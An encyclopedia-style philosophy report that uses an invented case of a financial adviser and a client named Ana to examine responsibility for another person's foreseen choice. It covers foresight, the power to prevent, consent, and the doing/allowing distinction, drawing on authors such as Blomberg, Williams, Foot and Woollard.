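# Responsibility for another's choice that one foresaw and could have prevented

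## The problem: a choice that someone foresaw and could have prevented

In moral philosophy, the problem of responsibility for another's choice is whether a party who foresees that someone else will choose badly, and could prevent it but does not, shares responsibility for the harm, and whether it matters that the other person chose freely or consented. Courts face versions of these questions. Theologians ask why a God who foresaw evil choices did not prevent them, and more recently the questions have come up for people who study AI systems that can predict what a user will agree to. In this report, the "foreseeing party" is the person, god, institution or AI system that expects the choice and could prevent it, and the "chooser" is the one who makes it.

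### Ana and her adviser

Take an invented example. Ana has some savings and a financial adviser. The adviser is 95% sure that she will agree to a certain risky investment if someone asks her, and 80% sure that she will lose her savings if she agrees. Multiplying the two gives a 76% chance that a request ends with the savings gone. Ana is an adult of sound mind who knows that the investment is risky. If nobody asks, she will leave her money where it is. Suppose that someone does ask, that she agrees, and that she loses everything. The adviser's part in this could take any of four forms:

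1. The watching case. A salesman from another firm asks Ana, and the adviser watches her sign. A word to her, or a hold on the account, would have stopped it.
2. The lock case. Ana has a spending lock on her account, which the adviser controls. She asks the adviser to lift it, the adviser does so, and she buys the investment from the salesman.
3. The form case. The adviser hands Ana the form. She fills it in and sends it off herself.
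4. The consent case. The adviser asks for Ana's consent, gets it, and then invests the money for her.

Ana's loss is the same in each case, but the adviser's conduct differs. The adviser who watches does nothing. The adviser who lifts the lock removes a barrier to the harm, which philosophers call enabling it. In the consent case, the adviser performs the last act, and Ana only agrees to it.

Many readers will think worse of the adviser as the list goes on, and this may be partly because they assume a motive, such as a commission. In this example, therefore, the adviser earns nothing from the sale and does not want Ana to be ruined. The adviser expects the loss without aiming at it. The example leaves open whether Ana has heard the two percentages, because that bears on how much her consent should count.

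### What "responsible" can mean

Someone who calls the adviser responsible might mean only that looking after Ana's money is the adviser's job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets this sense aside as a matter of obligation. A clearer word for it is "duty", meaning something a person ought or ought not to do. The adviser has duties to Ana before anything goes wrong. A stranger at the next desk who knew the same percentages would have weaker duties, or perhaps none.

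Moral responsibility also differs from purely causal responsibility. In the encyclopedia's example, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it is doubtful whether they are morally responsible for it. The courier who carries Ana's form to the salesman's office is in much the same position.

*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) defines moral responsibility as the relation between a person and an act or outcome that would make the person a fitting target of blame if the act or outcome was bad, or of praise if it was good. On that definition, people are morally responsible even for things nobody would think of judging, such as putting on a jacket. Blomberg offers five conditions that together suffice for responsibility for an act: the person directly controls the act, knows what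 they are doing, knows its moral significance, is capable of moral feelings such as guilt and indignation, and acts on desires that nobody planted by manipulation. Two more conditions make the person blameworthy: the act must be wrong, and it must show ill will, indifference or a lack of concern. Blame here chiefly means other people's moral anger and the person's own guilt.

In the form case, the adviser can easily meet the first five conditions for the act of handing over the form. The argument will be about the sixth and seventh.

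That still covers only the handing over, but people blame the adviser for the loss. The encyclopedia connects the two with a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. If an agent is responsible for one thing, that thing causes another, and the agent knew or should have known that it was likely to, then the agent is responsible for the second thing too. Blomberg uses a narrower version, in which the agent must also have intended the result. Ana's adviser foresaw the loss but did not intend it, so Sartorio's principle applies to the adviser and Blomberg's does not. Blomberg's version gives only a sufficient condition, though, so the adviser may still be responsible for the loss. The watching case is more complicated because philosophers disagree about whether a failure to act can cause anything. According to the encyclopedia, some think a failure to act causes an outcome if the outcome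 would not have occurred had the person acted.

Liability is also a separate matter. A person is liable for a harm if they owe compensation for it or are open to some other legal or moral burden because of it.

Small changes to the example show how these notions differ. Ana is morally responsible for signing because she did so freely and knowingly. But the money was her own, so unless someone else depended on it, she has wronged nobody and is better described as imprudent than blameworthy. If she signed in a panic over her debts, that is a second reason to judge her less harshly. Honoré (1998) held that moral blame and legal liability are narrower notions than responsibility, and that people whose circumstances distorted their freedom to choose can be both responsible and victims of circumstance.

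Suppose the adviser keeps quiet out of indifference and the investment succeeds, as it has a one in five chance of doing. The silence is as blameworthy as before, but there is no loss to compensate. Suppose instead that the adviser had put Ana's money, after proper checks, into a sound fund that then collapsed. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that someone can be responsible for a bad outcome without being at fault, mainly because it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. A duty to make reparation in such a case typically extends a responsibility that the person already had for that part of someone's affairs. On this view, the careful adviser may owe Ana something without deserving blame.

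### Two people, one harm

Ana's responsibility may not reduce the adviser's. Blomberg makes a similar point about blame, rejecting what he calls the "pie model", on which blame for a wrong comes in a fixed amount that has to be divided among the people involved.

In a case Blomberg uses, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar, an armed robber, loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. He also knows Omar well enough to estimate a 0.8 probability that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed if he hears the truth. Stringer tells Omar the truth. Omar feels a desire for revenge that he could resist, freely decides to act on it, and shoots Mouzone. Blomberg compares this with a second case in which Stringer fires the gun himself, again with a 0.8 chance of killing Mouzone, and argues that Stringer is fully blameworthy for the killing in both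 cases. Omar is also fully blameworthy in the first case.

"Fully" here means that the person has no excuse and is blameworthy in proportion to the badness that they intended and foresaw. It does not mean "solely". Each man is responsible for his own will, so if Omar kills with a cruelty that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the cruelty.

Many philosophers reject Blomberg's conclusion about Stringer, and Blomberg lists a good number of them. Rejecting the pie model is a more modest step, and it is the one that matters here. If blame is not a fixed quantity, blaming Ana does not by itself clear the adviser. Anyone who wants to clear the adviser has to explain how Ana's choice changes the adviser's own relation to the loss.

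Stringer's guilt also cannot simply pass to the adviser, because Stringer acts and wants the death. Blomberg leaves omissions aside and suggests that a person who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrongdoing is less than fully blameworthy for it. The victims also differ, since Mouzone agreed to nothing, whereas Ana both makes the choice and suffers from it.

### The argument in premises

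The case against the adviser, and against foreseeing parties in general, runs as follows:

1. The foreseeing party foresaw the choice and the harm that would probably come of it.
2. It could have prevented the choice at acceptable cost.
3. Whoever foresees a harm and can prevent it at acceptable cost, but does not, shares responsibility for it.
4. So the foreseeing party shares responsibility for the harm.

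The first two premises are claims about a particular case. Most of the disagreement is about the third, which is a general moral principle.

The best-known relative of premise 3 is the doctrine that Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, called negative responsibility. According to this doctrine, if I know that one outcome will follow if I do something and a worse one if I refrain, and I voluntarily refrain, I am responsible for the worse one. Williams attributed the doctrine to consequentialism, the family of theories on which only the goodness of outcomes determines whether an act is right, and criticised it. Premise 3 is weaker. It covers only harms, exempts people for whom prevention would be too great a burden, and assigns a share of the responsibility without fixing its size. Someone could accept it and still think consequentialism is false.

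Williams tested the doctrine on a traveller called Jim, who can save the rest of a group of twenty captive villagers only by shooting one himself. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill them all. After a refusal, the relatives of the dead would say to Jim, "You could have prevented it", and Williams granted that they would be right. He also accepted that one might speak "in some sense" of Jim's responsibility for the killings, since Pedro would not have carried them out if Jim had accepted. But he denied that Jim would have made them happen, because Pedro would be acting on his own intentions and projects, and the refusal would only leave him an opportunity.

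Williams thought it no adequate answer for Jim to say that the matter was none of his business, so he was not defending keeping one's hands clean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he even supposed, rather grudgingly, that Jim ought to shoot. He objected that the doctrine ignores the difference between one's own agency and other people's. He also left aside how sure a person must be to count as knowing, so it is unclear whether an adviser who is 95% sure "knows".

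Premise 3 ignores two distinctions, which a handout on Williams in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* helps to separate. The first is between doing something and allowing it to happen. The second is between what I do and what another person does that I could have stopped. Someone could hold that only the second matters. I would then be just as responsible for a baby's death if I left the baby underwater after it slipped in the bath as if I pushed it under, but less accountable for other people's acts that I fail to prevent than for my own. Both distinctions favour the watching adviser, who did nothing while Ana and the salesman did everything. Both count against the adviser in the consent case, at least for the last step.

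### The two replies

The adviser's first reply is that the choice was Ana's own. English and American criminal law contains a strong form of this idea, called the autonomy doctrine. Blomberg quotes it from the jurist Glanville Williams. Under this doctrine, someone who starts a dangerous course of action will often be responsible for what follows if nobody else steps in. But if a second person of responsible age and sound mind then acts with full knowledge, and free of pressure created by the first, the second person replaces the first as the responsible actor. The philosopher H. D. Lewis went further in 1948 and denied that anyone can be responsible, in the proper ethical sense, for another's conduct. Blomberg suspects that Lewis would have denied responsibility for outcomes altogether. If so, his principle would excuse the adviser only by excusing nearly everyone, including Ana, for anything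 that happens beyond their own will.

The second reply is that Ana consented, and a person is not wronged by what they validly consent to. Lawyers call this principle *volenti non fit injuria*.

Both replies appeal to Ana's decision, and people tend to confuse them in conversation, but they address different questions. The first concerns the link between the adviser and the loss, and Stringer could use it about Omar as readily as the adviser uses it about Ana. The second concerns whether Ana has any complaint. Stringer can't use it, because the man who died had not agreed to anything. The second reply also depends on what Ana agreed to, and with whom. In the watching case, she gave her consent to the salesman, not the adviser. In the lock case, she asked the adviser to remove a protection. She agreed to exactly what the adviser then did only in the consent case.

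### Where each step comes under test

The next section discusses premises 1 and 2, including whether 95% confidence is enough to count as foresight. Premise 3 needs several sections. It seems to make the adviser who watches as guilty as the adviser who lifts the lock, which is hard to accept if allowing a harm and enabling it differ morally. After the section on that difference, another covers the first reply to the argument, which concerns a free choice that falls between an act and a harm. The section on complicity then discusses whether failing to prevent a wrong can be a way of taking part in it. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the foreseeing party has some share of the responsibility, so a separate section discusses the size of that share.

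The problem of evil is the hardest test of premise 3, because the first two premises are hard to deny about a God who knows everything and can do anything. The section on volenti covers the second reply, and the section after it covers how judges have handled both replies. The last two tests concern AI systems. The first is whether premises 1 and 2 are true of them, and the second is whether the consent case changes when the one asking for consent is an AI system that had already predicted the answer would be yes.

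## Foresight and the power to prevent

The adviser's 95% is a forecast of what Ana would do if someone asked her to invest, and it leaves open whether anyone will ask. Conditional foresight of this kind is knowing, with some probability, what someone would choose in a given situation. Plain foreknowledge is knowing that a choice will be made. Adams (1991), in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, draws the same distinction for a God who is never wrong. Theologians call knowledge of what will happen "simple foreknowledge". "Middle knowledge", a term from the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, is knowledge of what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation, including situations that never arise.

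Someone who says "I knew she would sign" could mean either. The difference matters because plain foreknowledge doesn't help anyone prevent what they foreknow.

### Why nobody can prevent what they foreknow

Suppose that the adviser is never wrong, and knows on Monday that Ana will sign on Friday. It seems that the adviser could use this knowledge to stop her, for instance by freezing her account on Thursday. But the supposition leads to a contradiction:

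1. On Monday, the adviser knows that Ana will sign on Friday.
2. Nobody can know something false, so Ana signs on Friday.
3. Suppose that the adviser freezes the account on Thursday and that Ana therefore does not sign.
4. Then it was false on Monday that she would sign on Friday.
5. So the adviser did not know it on Monday, which contradicts step 1.

If the adviser had prevented the choice, the adviser could not have foreknown it, because it would never have happened. If an ordinary adviser predicts that Ana will sign and then stops her, either the prediction was wrong or it was conditional, meaning "she will sign unless I step in".

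The proof shows that no one both foreknows a choice and prevents it, but it doesn't show that the adviser lacked the power to freeze the account. Fischer (2009), in *More on Molinism*, sets out a stronger argument, which starts from the idea that people can do only what is compatible with the whole past. If an infallible being believed on Monday that Ana would sign on Friday, that belief is part of the past by Friday, and her refusing is incompatible with it, so she can't refuse. The same reasoning would apply to anyone who might stop her, which would make premise 2 false wherever the foreknowledge was infallible. There are several replies. Open theists, for example, deny that God has such beliefs about free choices in advance. The argument doesn't apply to an adviser who can be wrong, because it depends on the belief being infallible.

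Fischer also explains why middle knowledge is more useful than simple foreknowledge. A God with only simple foreknowledge has to take people's future free behaviour as "given", while a God with middle knowledge can consult the conditionals before deciding which possible world to make actual. Similarly, the adviser can compare "if I say nothing, she will probably sign" with "if I freeze the account, she will keep her savings" while both futures are still open.

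### Whether plain foreknowledge is good for anything

Philosophers of religion have asked whether simple foreknowledge would help God govern the world. Hunt (2009), in *Contra Hasker*, thinks it would, and imagines God playing rock-paper-scissors against Satan. God chooses first but keeps his choice secret, Satan then chooses freely, and God reveals his choice. If God foreknows Satan's choice, he will always win a game he might otherwise lose. One case like this is enough to refute the claim that simple foreknowledge is never useful.

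Hunt's opponent, William Hasker, had argued that a decision based on foreknowledge must come after that foreknowledge in the order of explanation, while a decision included in the foreknowledge must come before it. Since complete foreknowledge includes all of God's own decisions, none of them could be based on it. Hunt replies that this treats two pieces of knowledge as one. God chooses rock because he knows that Satan will choose scissors. That choice then explains God's knowledge that he will choose rock. On Hasker's reasoning, Hunt says, nobody could be both a father and a son, because he would have to be born before and after "that person".

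Hasker (2024) argues in *Et Tu, Zimmerman?* that simple foreknowledge would leave God with no open options. If God consulted the whole future, including his own actions, he would have nothing left to decide. Defenders of simple foreknowledge therefore say that God consults only part of it, which Hasker compares to a child peeking between her fingers at hide-and-seek. Hasker replies that the rest of the knowledge still exists, so the future is already settled, including God's decisions. This is unlikely to persuade the defenders, because it is close to the argument that foreknowledge rules out free choice, which they have already rejected.

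Who wins this dispute hardly matters for preventing harm, but one part of it is more relevant. Hasker discusses a principle that no decision can depend on a belief about a future event if that event depends on the decision. His example is the evacuation of Dunkirk in 1940, when calm weather and fog helped the Allied troops escape. If God arranged the weather because he foreknew that the Germans would surround the troops, the weather might have affected how the troops moved and so how they came to be surrounded. Hunt (1993), in *Divine providence and simple foreknowledge*, suggested that God could have spoiled the German airmen's sausages instead. Hasker answers that even a rotting sausage gives off gas and heat, whose effects nobody can confine.

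Prevention by itself violates the principle. The adviser would freeze the account because of a belief that Ana will sign, but whether she signs depends on whether the adviser freezes the account. In Hunt's game, God responds to Satan's choice without changing it. An adviser with plain foreknowledge could likewise respond to Ana's signing, for example by finding her a good lawyer for the following week, but could not stop her from signing.

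The argument against foreseeing parties therefore needs conditional foresight, but that foresight need not be infallible. Adams doubts that anyone could have infallible conditional foresight, because a claim about what a person would freely have done in a situation that never arose has no actual choice to make it true. The adviser claims only to know what Ana would probably do, and her past behaviour can support that claim. Even Hasker, an open theist who denies that God has complete foreknowledge of free choices, accepts that God knows people's propensities and how likely they are to make particular choices.

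### Foreseeing and intending

Philosophers who think it matters morally that the adviser does not aim at Ana's loss often appeal to the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a moderate version, on which a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing the same harm as a means to the same end. In the usual illustration, a terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. One way to tell the two apart is that only the terror bomber's plan would fail if all the civilians survived.

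The adviser passes this test because none of the adviser's plans would fail if Ana's investment did well. This would be true even if the adviser earned a commission, provided it was paid whether Ana won or lost. An adviser who had bet against the investment would fail the test, since the bet would pay off only through the loss.

But the doctrine excuses a foreseen harm only when it is a side effect of pursuing a good end, and that end is important enough to justify it. An adviser who stays silent to avoid an awkward phone call has no such end. Respect for Ana's right to run her own affairs is a better candidate, but the adviser would have to show that it was really the reason for the silence.

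Premise 1 also does not mention intention. In *Agency without Action*, Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024) distinguish unwitting omissions, where people would have behaved differently if they had known better, from witting ones. A witting omission can involve a direct intent to harm, but it only requires that the person knows something bad will probably happen and does not try to prevent it. The watching adviser's omission is therefore witting even without an intent to harm.

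### How sure the foreseeing party must be

People can be more or less aware of a coming harm. For Ana's adviser, the main possibilities look like this:

| State of mind | What it would mean for the adviser |
|---|---|
| Certainty | The adviser has no doubt that Ana would agree and lose her savings. |
| High probability | The adviser puts the chance of a loss at 76%. |
| Recklessness | The adviser knows that there is a serious risk and lets it run without good reason. |
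| Wilful blindness | The adviser suspects a fraud and avoids reading the prospectus so as not to find out. |
| "Should have known" | The adviser never thinks about the risk, though a competent adviser would have. |

The order is only rough. Recklessness depends on both the size of a known risk and what a person does about it, so an adviser who estimates the chance at 76% can also be reckless. A wilfully blind adviser may know less than a reckless one and be no less to blame, having chosen not to know.

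The last row is different because the adviser foresees nothing. People do blame others in such cases. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* gives the example of someone who leaves a dog in a hot car, and notes that such blame is puzzling if responsibility requires awareness and control. Whatever the solution, an adviser who merely should have known does not satisfy premise 1, so the case against that adviser would have to rest on a duty to find out.

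For the same reason, 95% confidence is enough. The adviser may not know that Ana will sign, since a one-in-twenty chance that she won't is arguably too large for knowledge. But the adviser does know that she very probably will, which is all premise 1 requires. There's no single percentage at which a risk starts to matter. A 10% risk that someone will lose their life savings is a good enough reason to make a phone call that might prevent it, but a 76% chance that Ana will lose the price of a lunch is not a reason to freeze her account.

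The foresight also has to come while the person can still act on it. Katz (2022), in *Proximate Cause in Moore's Act and Crime*, discusses Decina, a driver prone to seizures whose driving led to a death. The court looked for a time when he had both acted and been reckless, and settled on the moment he began to drive, because he already knew about the seizures. Similarly, an adviser who is on a plane when Ana signs has no excuse if, the day before, the adviser already foresaw that she would sign and had time to warn her.

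### What the power to prevent requires

Premise 2 is true only if the foreseeing party knew of something it could have done without unacceptable sacrifice. The Prindle Institute (2022) illustrates this with a lifeguard, Sylvia, who fails to save a drowning swimmer. She is responsible because she had the training, knew what was happening and had an obligation as a lifeguard. A surfer without the training could truthfully say that he was unable to save the swimmer. Sylvia's obligation is a separate matter that belongs with premise 3.

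People can fail at something they are able to do. A golfer who misses a short putt may still have been able to sink it, as the philosopher J. L. Austin said of himself. Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, builds on this example and distinguishes how likely an attempt is to fail from how much effort it takes. Trying to hit the bullseye at darts takes little effort but often fails, while cooking a three-course meal may take a great deal of effort and hardly ever fail.

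The adviser's options differ in the same way. Suppose a warning would lower the chance that Ana agrees from 95% to 40%. The chance of a loss would then fall from 76% to 32%. A warning is easy to give, but it often won't work. Freezing the account would reduce the chance of a loss to zero for as long as the freeze lasted, but it would impose a greater burden, part of it on Ana, who would lose control of her own money.

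Another of Storrs-Fox's examples illustrates the need to know about the option. A terrible runner sees a thief but doesn't try to catch her, reasonably believing that he would fail. In fact, a drug someone put in his tea has made him incredibly fast. He could have caught her, but he is plausibly not responsible for failing to. Similarly, an adviser who had no reason to think that the firm allowed account freezes would have an excuse for not using one, though not for saying nothing.

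Tannenbaum argues in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame* that people can be morally responsible for failing to help even if the failure was neither wrong nor blameworthy. Suppose the adviser could have stopped Ana only by revealing another client's secrets. On Tannenbaum's view, the adviser might be responsible for not stopping her and still deserve no blame. If that is right, premise 3 is more cautious than it has to be, but this doesn't weaken the argument.

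### When prevention would have failed anyway

Unlike the runner, who had a power he did not know about, the man in "Sharks", a case from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, believes he has a power that he lacks. As Swenson (2016) tells it in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, John sees a child drowning and believes he could easily save the child, but he is too lazy to try. The child drowns. John doesn't know that sharks in the water would have eaten him if he had gone in.

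In an earlier paper, *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) held that John may be responsible for deciding not to try, and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, because the child would have died whatever John did. Malice would not change this. Fischer's other example is Sue, who hates the local farmers and refuses to do a rain dance she believes would end their drought. She may deserve blame for her attitude, but she is not responsible for the drought.

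Suppose that Ana had decided to ignore all warnings and that the adviser could not freeze her account. If the adviser said nothing out of indifference, the silence would still be blameworthy, but premise 2 would be false, so the argument would not establish that the adviser was responsible for the loss.

Cyr challenges this verdict in *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions* by comparing "Sharks" with a famous kind of example from Harry Frankfurt. Jones votes for a candidate for his own reasons. Unknown to him, a man called Black has put a chip in his brain that would have made him vote the same way if he had leaned towards anyone else. Jones seems responsible for his vote although he could not have done otherwise. Cyr argues that philosophers who accept this should say that John, too, is responsible for failing to save the child. Almost everyone else who has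 written about "Sharks" disagrees, but Cyr reports that Cova (2017) found people's intuitions about it were quite mixed.

It seems not to matter whether the obstacle is a person. In a variant that Swenson discusses, the sharks are in a pen, and a hidden observer who wants the child to drown would release them if John dived in. Fischer and Ravizza count John as responsible here because they set aside events that did not happen but would have started a new chain of causes leading to the death. Swenson objects that the observer would have acted only because John dived in, just as the free sharks would have attacked only because he did. The objection seems right. If a manager would have unfrozen the account within minutes, a freeze by Ana's adviser would have done her no more good than a warning that she ignored.

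The philosopher Randolph Clarke proposes that a person is responsible for not doing something only if they would have been able to do it had they intended to, a condition that treats both shark cases alike. Swenson replies with a version of the voting case in which Black steps in only after Jones has formed an intention to vote for someone other than candidate A. Jones still seems responsible for voting for A, and so, presumably, for not voting for B. But Clarke's condition implies that he is not responsible for not voting for B. This is a serious problem for a general theory of responsibility, but Premise 2 needs only an account of the ability to prevent something. Clarke's idea provides a good one, on which a foreseeing party could have prevented a choice if it would probably have succeeded had it tried.

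So far the adviser has only failed to act, which is different from causing a harm that would have happened anyway. Stump and Fischer discuss a case in which Betty helps to cause an avalanche that destroys a camp, but a goat also kicks loose a boulder that is enough to bring the avalanche down. They hold that Betty is at least partly responsible for the destruction. Under Peter van Inwagen's "principle of possible prevention", which *Reply to van Inwagen* disputes, people are responsible only for facts that they were once able to prevent. The principle would clear Betty if she could not have saved the camp. It would also clear one of two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment, which is hard to believe.

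In the consent case, then, the adviser can't escape responsibility by pointing out that a rival firm would have invested Ana's money an hour later. Levy, in *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable*, agrees that inevitability normally does not excuse a person when the backup cause never comes into play, except that it might excuse someone who knew about the backup and what it would do. An adviser who knew the rival's plans could try to claim this excuse. But the rival may know the adviser's plans just as well. If the excuse worked for one, it would work for the other, and neither would be responsible for a loss that Ana would have avoided if both had refused.

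## Doing, allowing and enabling harm

Premise 3 of the argument does not distinguish between an adviser who invests Ana's savings and one who watches her sign them away. Many moral philosophers think it should, because they hold that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it, a view called the doctrine of doing and allowing.

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot defends the doctrine with two stories about a party driving to save five people from the tide. In the first, they hear of a man in danger elsewhere but have no time to save him as well. In the second, a man lies trapped on a narrow, rocky path, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. In both cases, one person dies if they drive on and five die if they don't. Foot thinks they may leave the first man to die of whatever threatens him, but may not run over the second.

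Similarly, suppose that on the day Ana is due to sign, the adviser is busy saving five other clients from a fraud and has no time to call her. The adviser may be right to help the five instead of calling Ana. But it would not be right to save them by taking Ana's savings, even if she lost the same amount.

### Whether killing is worse than letting die

Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, tried to refute the doctrine with two cases that differ only in whether a man kills a child or lets him die. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones goes into the bathroom meaning to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the boy's head back under, but doesn't need to, and watches him drown. Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that the difference between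 killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in itself. He thought most killings seem worse than most cases of letting die because of other factors, such as the killer's motive.

Some philosophers deny that the two men are morally equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports a test by Frances Kamm, who asks us to suppose that killing one of the men would bring the boy back to life. Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones.

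Warren Quinn's reply, which the encyclopedia also describes, works even if the two men are equally bad. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but if neither has a justification, the break-in by the police is at least as bad. So how much justification an act needs doesn't settle how much blame it deserves when it has none. Quinn thought that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm. Since neither Smith nor Jones had a justification, comparing them can't show whether killing needs a stronger justification than letting someone die.

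Foot answers Rachels that Jones failed in charity and in the special duty of care that people owe to children, and that this failure can be as bad as a killing. In other circumstances, like those of the rescue party, something may override the duty to help without overriding the duty not to kill.

So "I only watched" is a weak defence for an adviser who keeps quiet out of indifference. The doctrine does not refute premise 3 either. Jonathan Bennett thought that only confused thinking could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem much like "I had nothing to do with it". But the doctrine affects how to read the premise's exemption for people who could prevent a harm only by taking on too great a burden. If the doctrine is true, a burden that excuses someone from stepping in may not excuse someone who only had to refrain from acting.

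A person can also do harm without making it certain. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a poisoner kills someone by adding small doses to their meals, although there was a 20% chance that the poison would not work. Likewise, if an adviser invests Ana's savings and loses them, the investment's one in five chance of success doesn't mean that the adviser merely allowed the loss.

### Harmful sequences

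Foot's account of the distinction between doing and allowing harm starts from how people explain a death. A coroner can often say what someone died of, such as poisoning, and we can then ask who started the fatal sequence of events. A person does the harm by starting the sequence or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, and allows the harm by letting the sequence run its course.

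Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described two ways of allowing. Forbearing to prevent is not stepping into a sequence already under way, as when someone could warn a man but lets him walk into a trap. Enabling is removing an obstacle, as in the lock case or when someone pulls out a plug and lets the water run. Enabling takes an act, so Foot's distinction between doing and allowing differs from the one between acts and omissions. An omission can also count as doing, since an actor who doesn't turn up generally spoils the performance.

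Foot thought the distinction mattered because it usually takes more to override a right to non-interference than a right to a service. Running over the trapped man would violate his right to non-interference, while leaving the other man behind only withholds a service. For example, nobody may commit murder to get food for their starving children, even though feeding one's children is among the strictest duties of aid.

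Quinn tried to explain why rights against interference should be stronger than rights to aid. If other people could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his body, and it would not be his in any interesting moral sense. Because the argument is about his say over his body, it gives no reason to forbid a harm that he wants. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that the argument does not identify anything special about rights against interference, since one could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

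Fiona Woollard has tried to fill this gap. According to the encyclopedia, she argues that for something to belong to us, we need protection both from people who would damage it and from demands that we use it for their benefit. We therefore need a rule against doing harm as well as permission to allow some harms. This defence is more convincing than Quinn's, but it helps Ana's adviser less than it would help a stranger, because a paid adviser has already agreed to spend some of their time for Ana's benefit.

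Foot's account still needs an explanation of what makes a harmful sequence independent of a person's behaviour. Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* discusses Quinn's example of a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The neighbour was arguably in no danger before the man left, but he still only allowed the death. Woollard concludes that it doesn't matter whether the threat existed before the person acted. On this view, an adviser who lifts Ana's spending lock a week before the salesman rings is in the same category as one who lifts it during the call.

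### Removing a barrier

A spending lock is a barrier to harm, and philosophers disagree about whether removing such a barrier is doing harm or allowing it. Three cases from the encyclopedia show the difficulty:

- Burning Building: A person jumps from a burning building. A firefighter has placed a net below that stands up by itself. The jumper's enemy pulls it away, and the jumper hits the ground and dies.
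- Impoverished Village: A client learns that, because of a misunderstanding, his accountant is about to sign away 10% of his income to save people in a remote village. He rings the accountant and stops the donation.
- Gallows: An innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck. Someone pulls the lever, the trapdoor opens and the man hangs.

Intuitively, the enemy and the person at the lever do harm, while the client merely allows it. A theory of barriers has to match these judgments or explain why they are mistaken.

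Quinn and Bennett count every removal of a barrier as doing harm. For Quinn, people do harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action. Pulling away a net is an action, but the client's phone call to stop the donation is too, which would mean the client kills the villagers. Quinn suggested that some cases might need special amendments to the theory but, as Woollard notes, never explained them. For Bennett, people do harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it. Most things the client could have done would have let the donation go through, so the client does harm on this account too. Bennett could accept this more easily than Quinn, since he thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm did not matter morally in itself.

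Bennett's test also goes wrong when someone else is ready to do the same harm. In a case from Howard-Snyder, an assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin waits to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would have left Victor dead anyway, so on Bennett's test Sassan merely lets Victor die. By the same reasoning, an adviser who invests Ana's money merely allows her loss if a rival firm was about to invest it.

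Samuel Rickless takes the opposite view, that removing a barrier to an existing threat always counts as allowing harm. His view gives the right answer about the client. Rickless thinks that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement of Burning Building, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five other people would merely let the jumper die. Gallows fits his view because nothing threatened the man until someone started a fatal sequence by pulling the lever.

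Woollard answers the point about malice with two cases in which the motive is the same. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building, and he either moves his own net, which was there to catch the jumper, or takes one that belongs to the jumper. Woollard thinks that he allows harm in the first case and does harm in the second, and that only the first is permissible. Malice can't explain this difference, since in both cases he wants only to save Violet. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) also argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly from cases in which people act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle will stay in place.

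A mixed account can treat some removals as doing and others as allowing. McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, separates them by three empirical factors: who provided the barrier, whether it keeps working without more from that person, and whether it is already in operation. People who remove a barrier merely allow harm if they provided it themselves and it either needs more from them or has not yet started to work. The client allows harm because he provided the money and the donation had not gone through, while the enemy, who provided nothing, does harm. Gallows is harder to classify on this account. If the person at the lever owns the trapdoor, keeping it shut arguably depends on that person's continuing help, and opening it might then count as letting the man die.

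Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, object that McMahan's criteria are not purely empirical. He counts aid as still needing something from the provider if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, and they take "properly belong" to mean that the provider may permissibly use them. A classification that depends on what is permissible can't explain why an act is permissible. But owning a barrier doesn't always make it permissible to remove it. Woollard imagines a man who takes away his own net just to protect its expensive frame from the heat, and many people would call that murder. Ownership can therefore help classify an act without settling whether it was permissible.

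Ownership is central to Woollard's own account. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard 2019) discusses a case in which a boulder is rolling towards Victor and only a parked car will stop it. Bob drives the car away. On this account, Bob does harm if the car is Victor's, but only allows harm if the car is his own. Woollard thinks that if a snake had bitten Bob and he had to drive to hospital at once, he could permissibly take his own car but not Victor's.

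Other philosophers put these cases in a category of their own. Matthew Hanser calls it "preventing people from being saved" and thinks it is no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the thing the victim needs doesn't belong to the person who removes it. Timothy Hall, who calls these cases "denials of resources", also thinks a lot depends on who has a right to the resource. Both can therefore condemn the enemy and excuse the client without saying that either did harm or merely allowed it.

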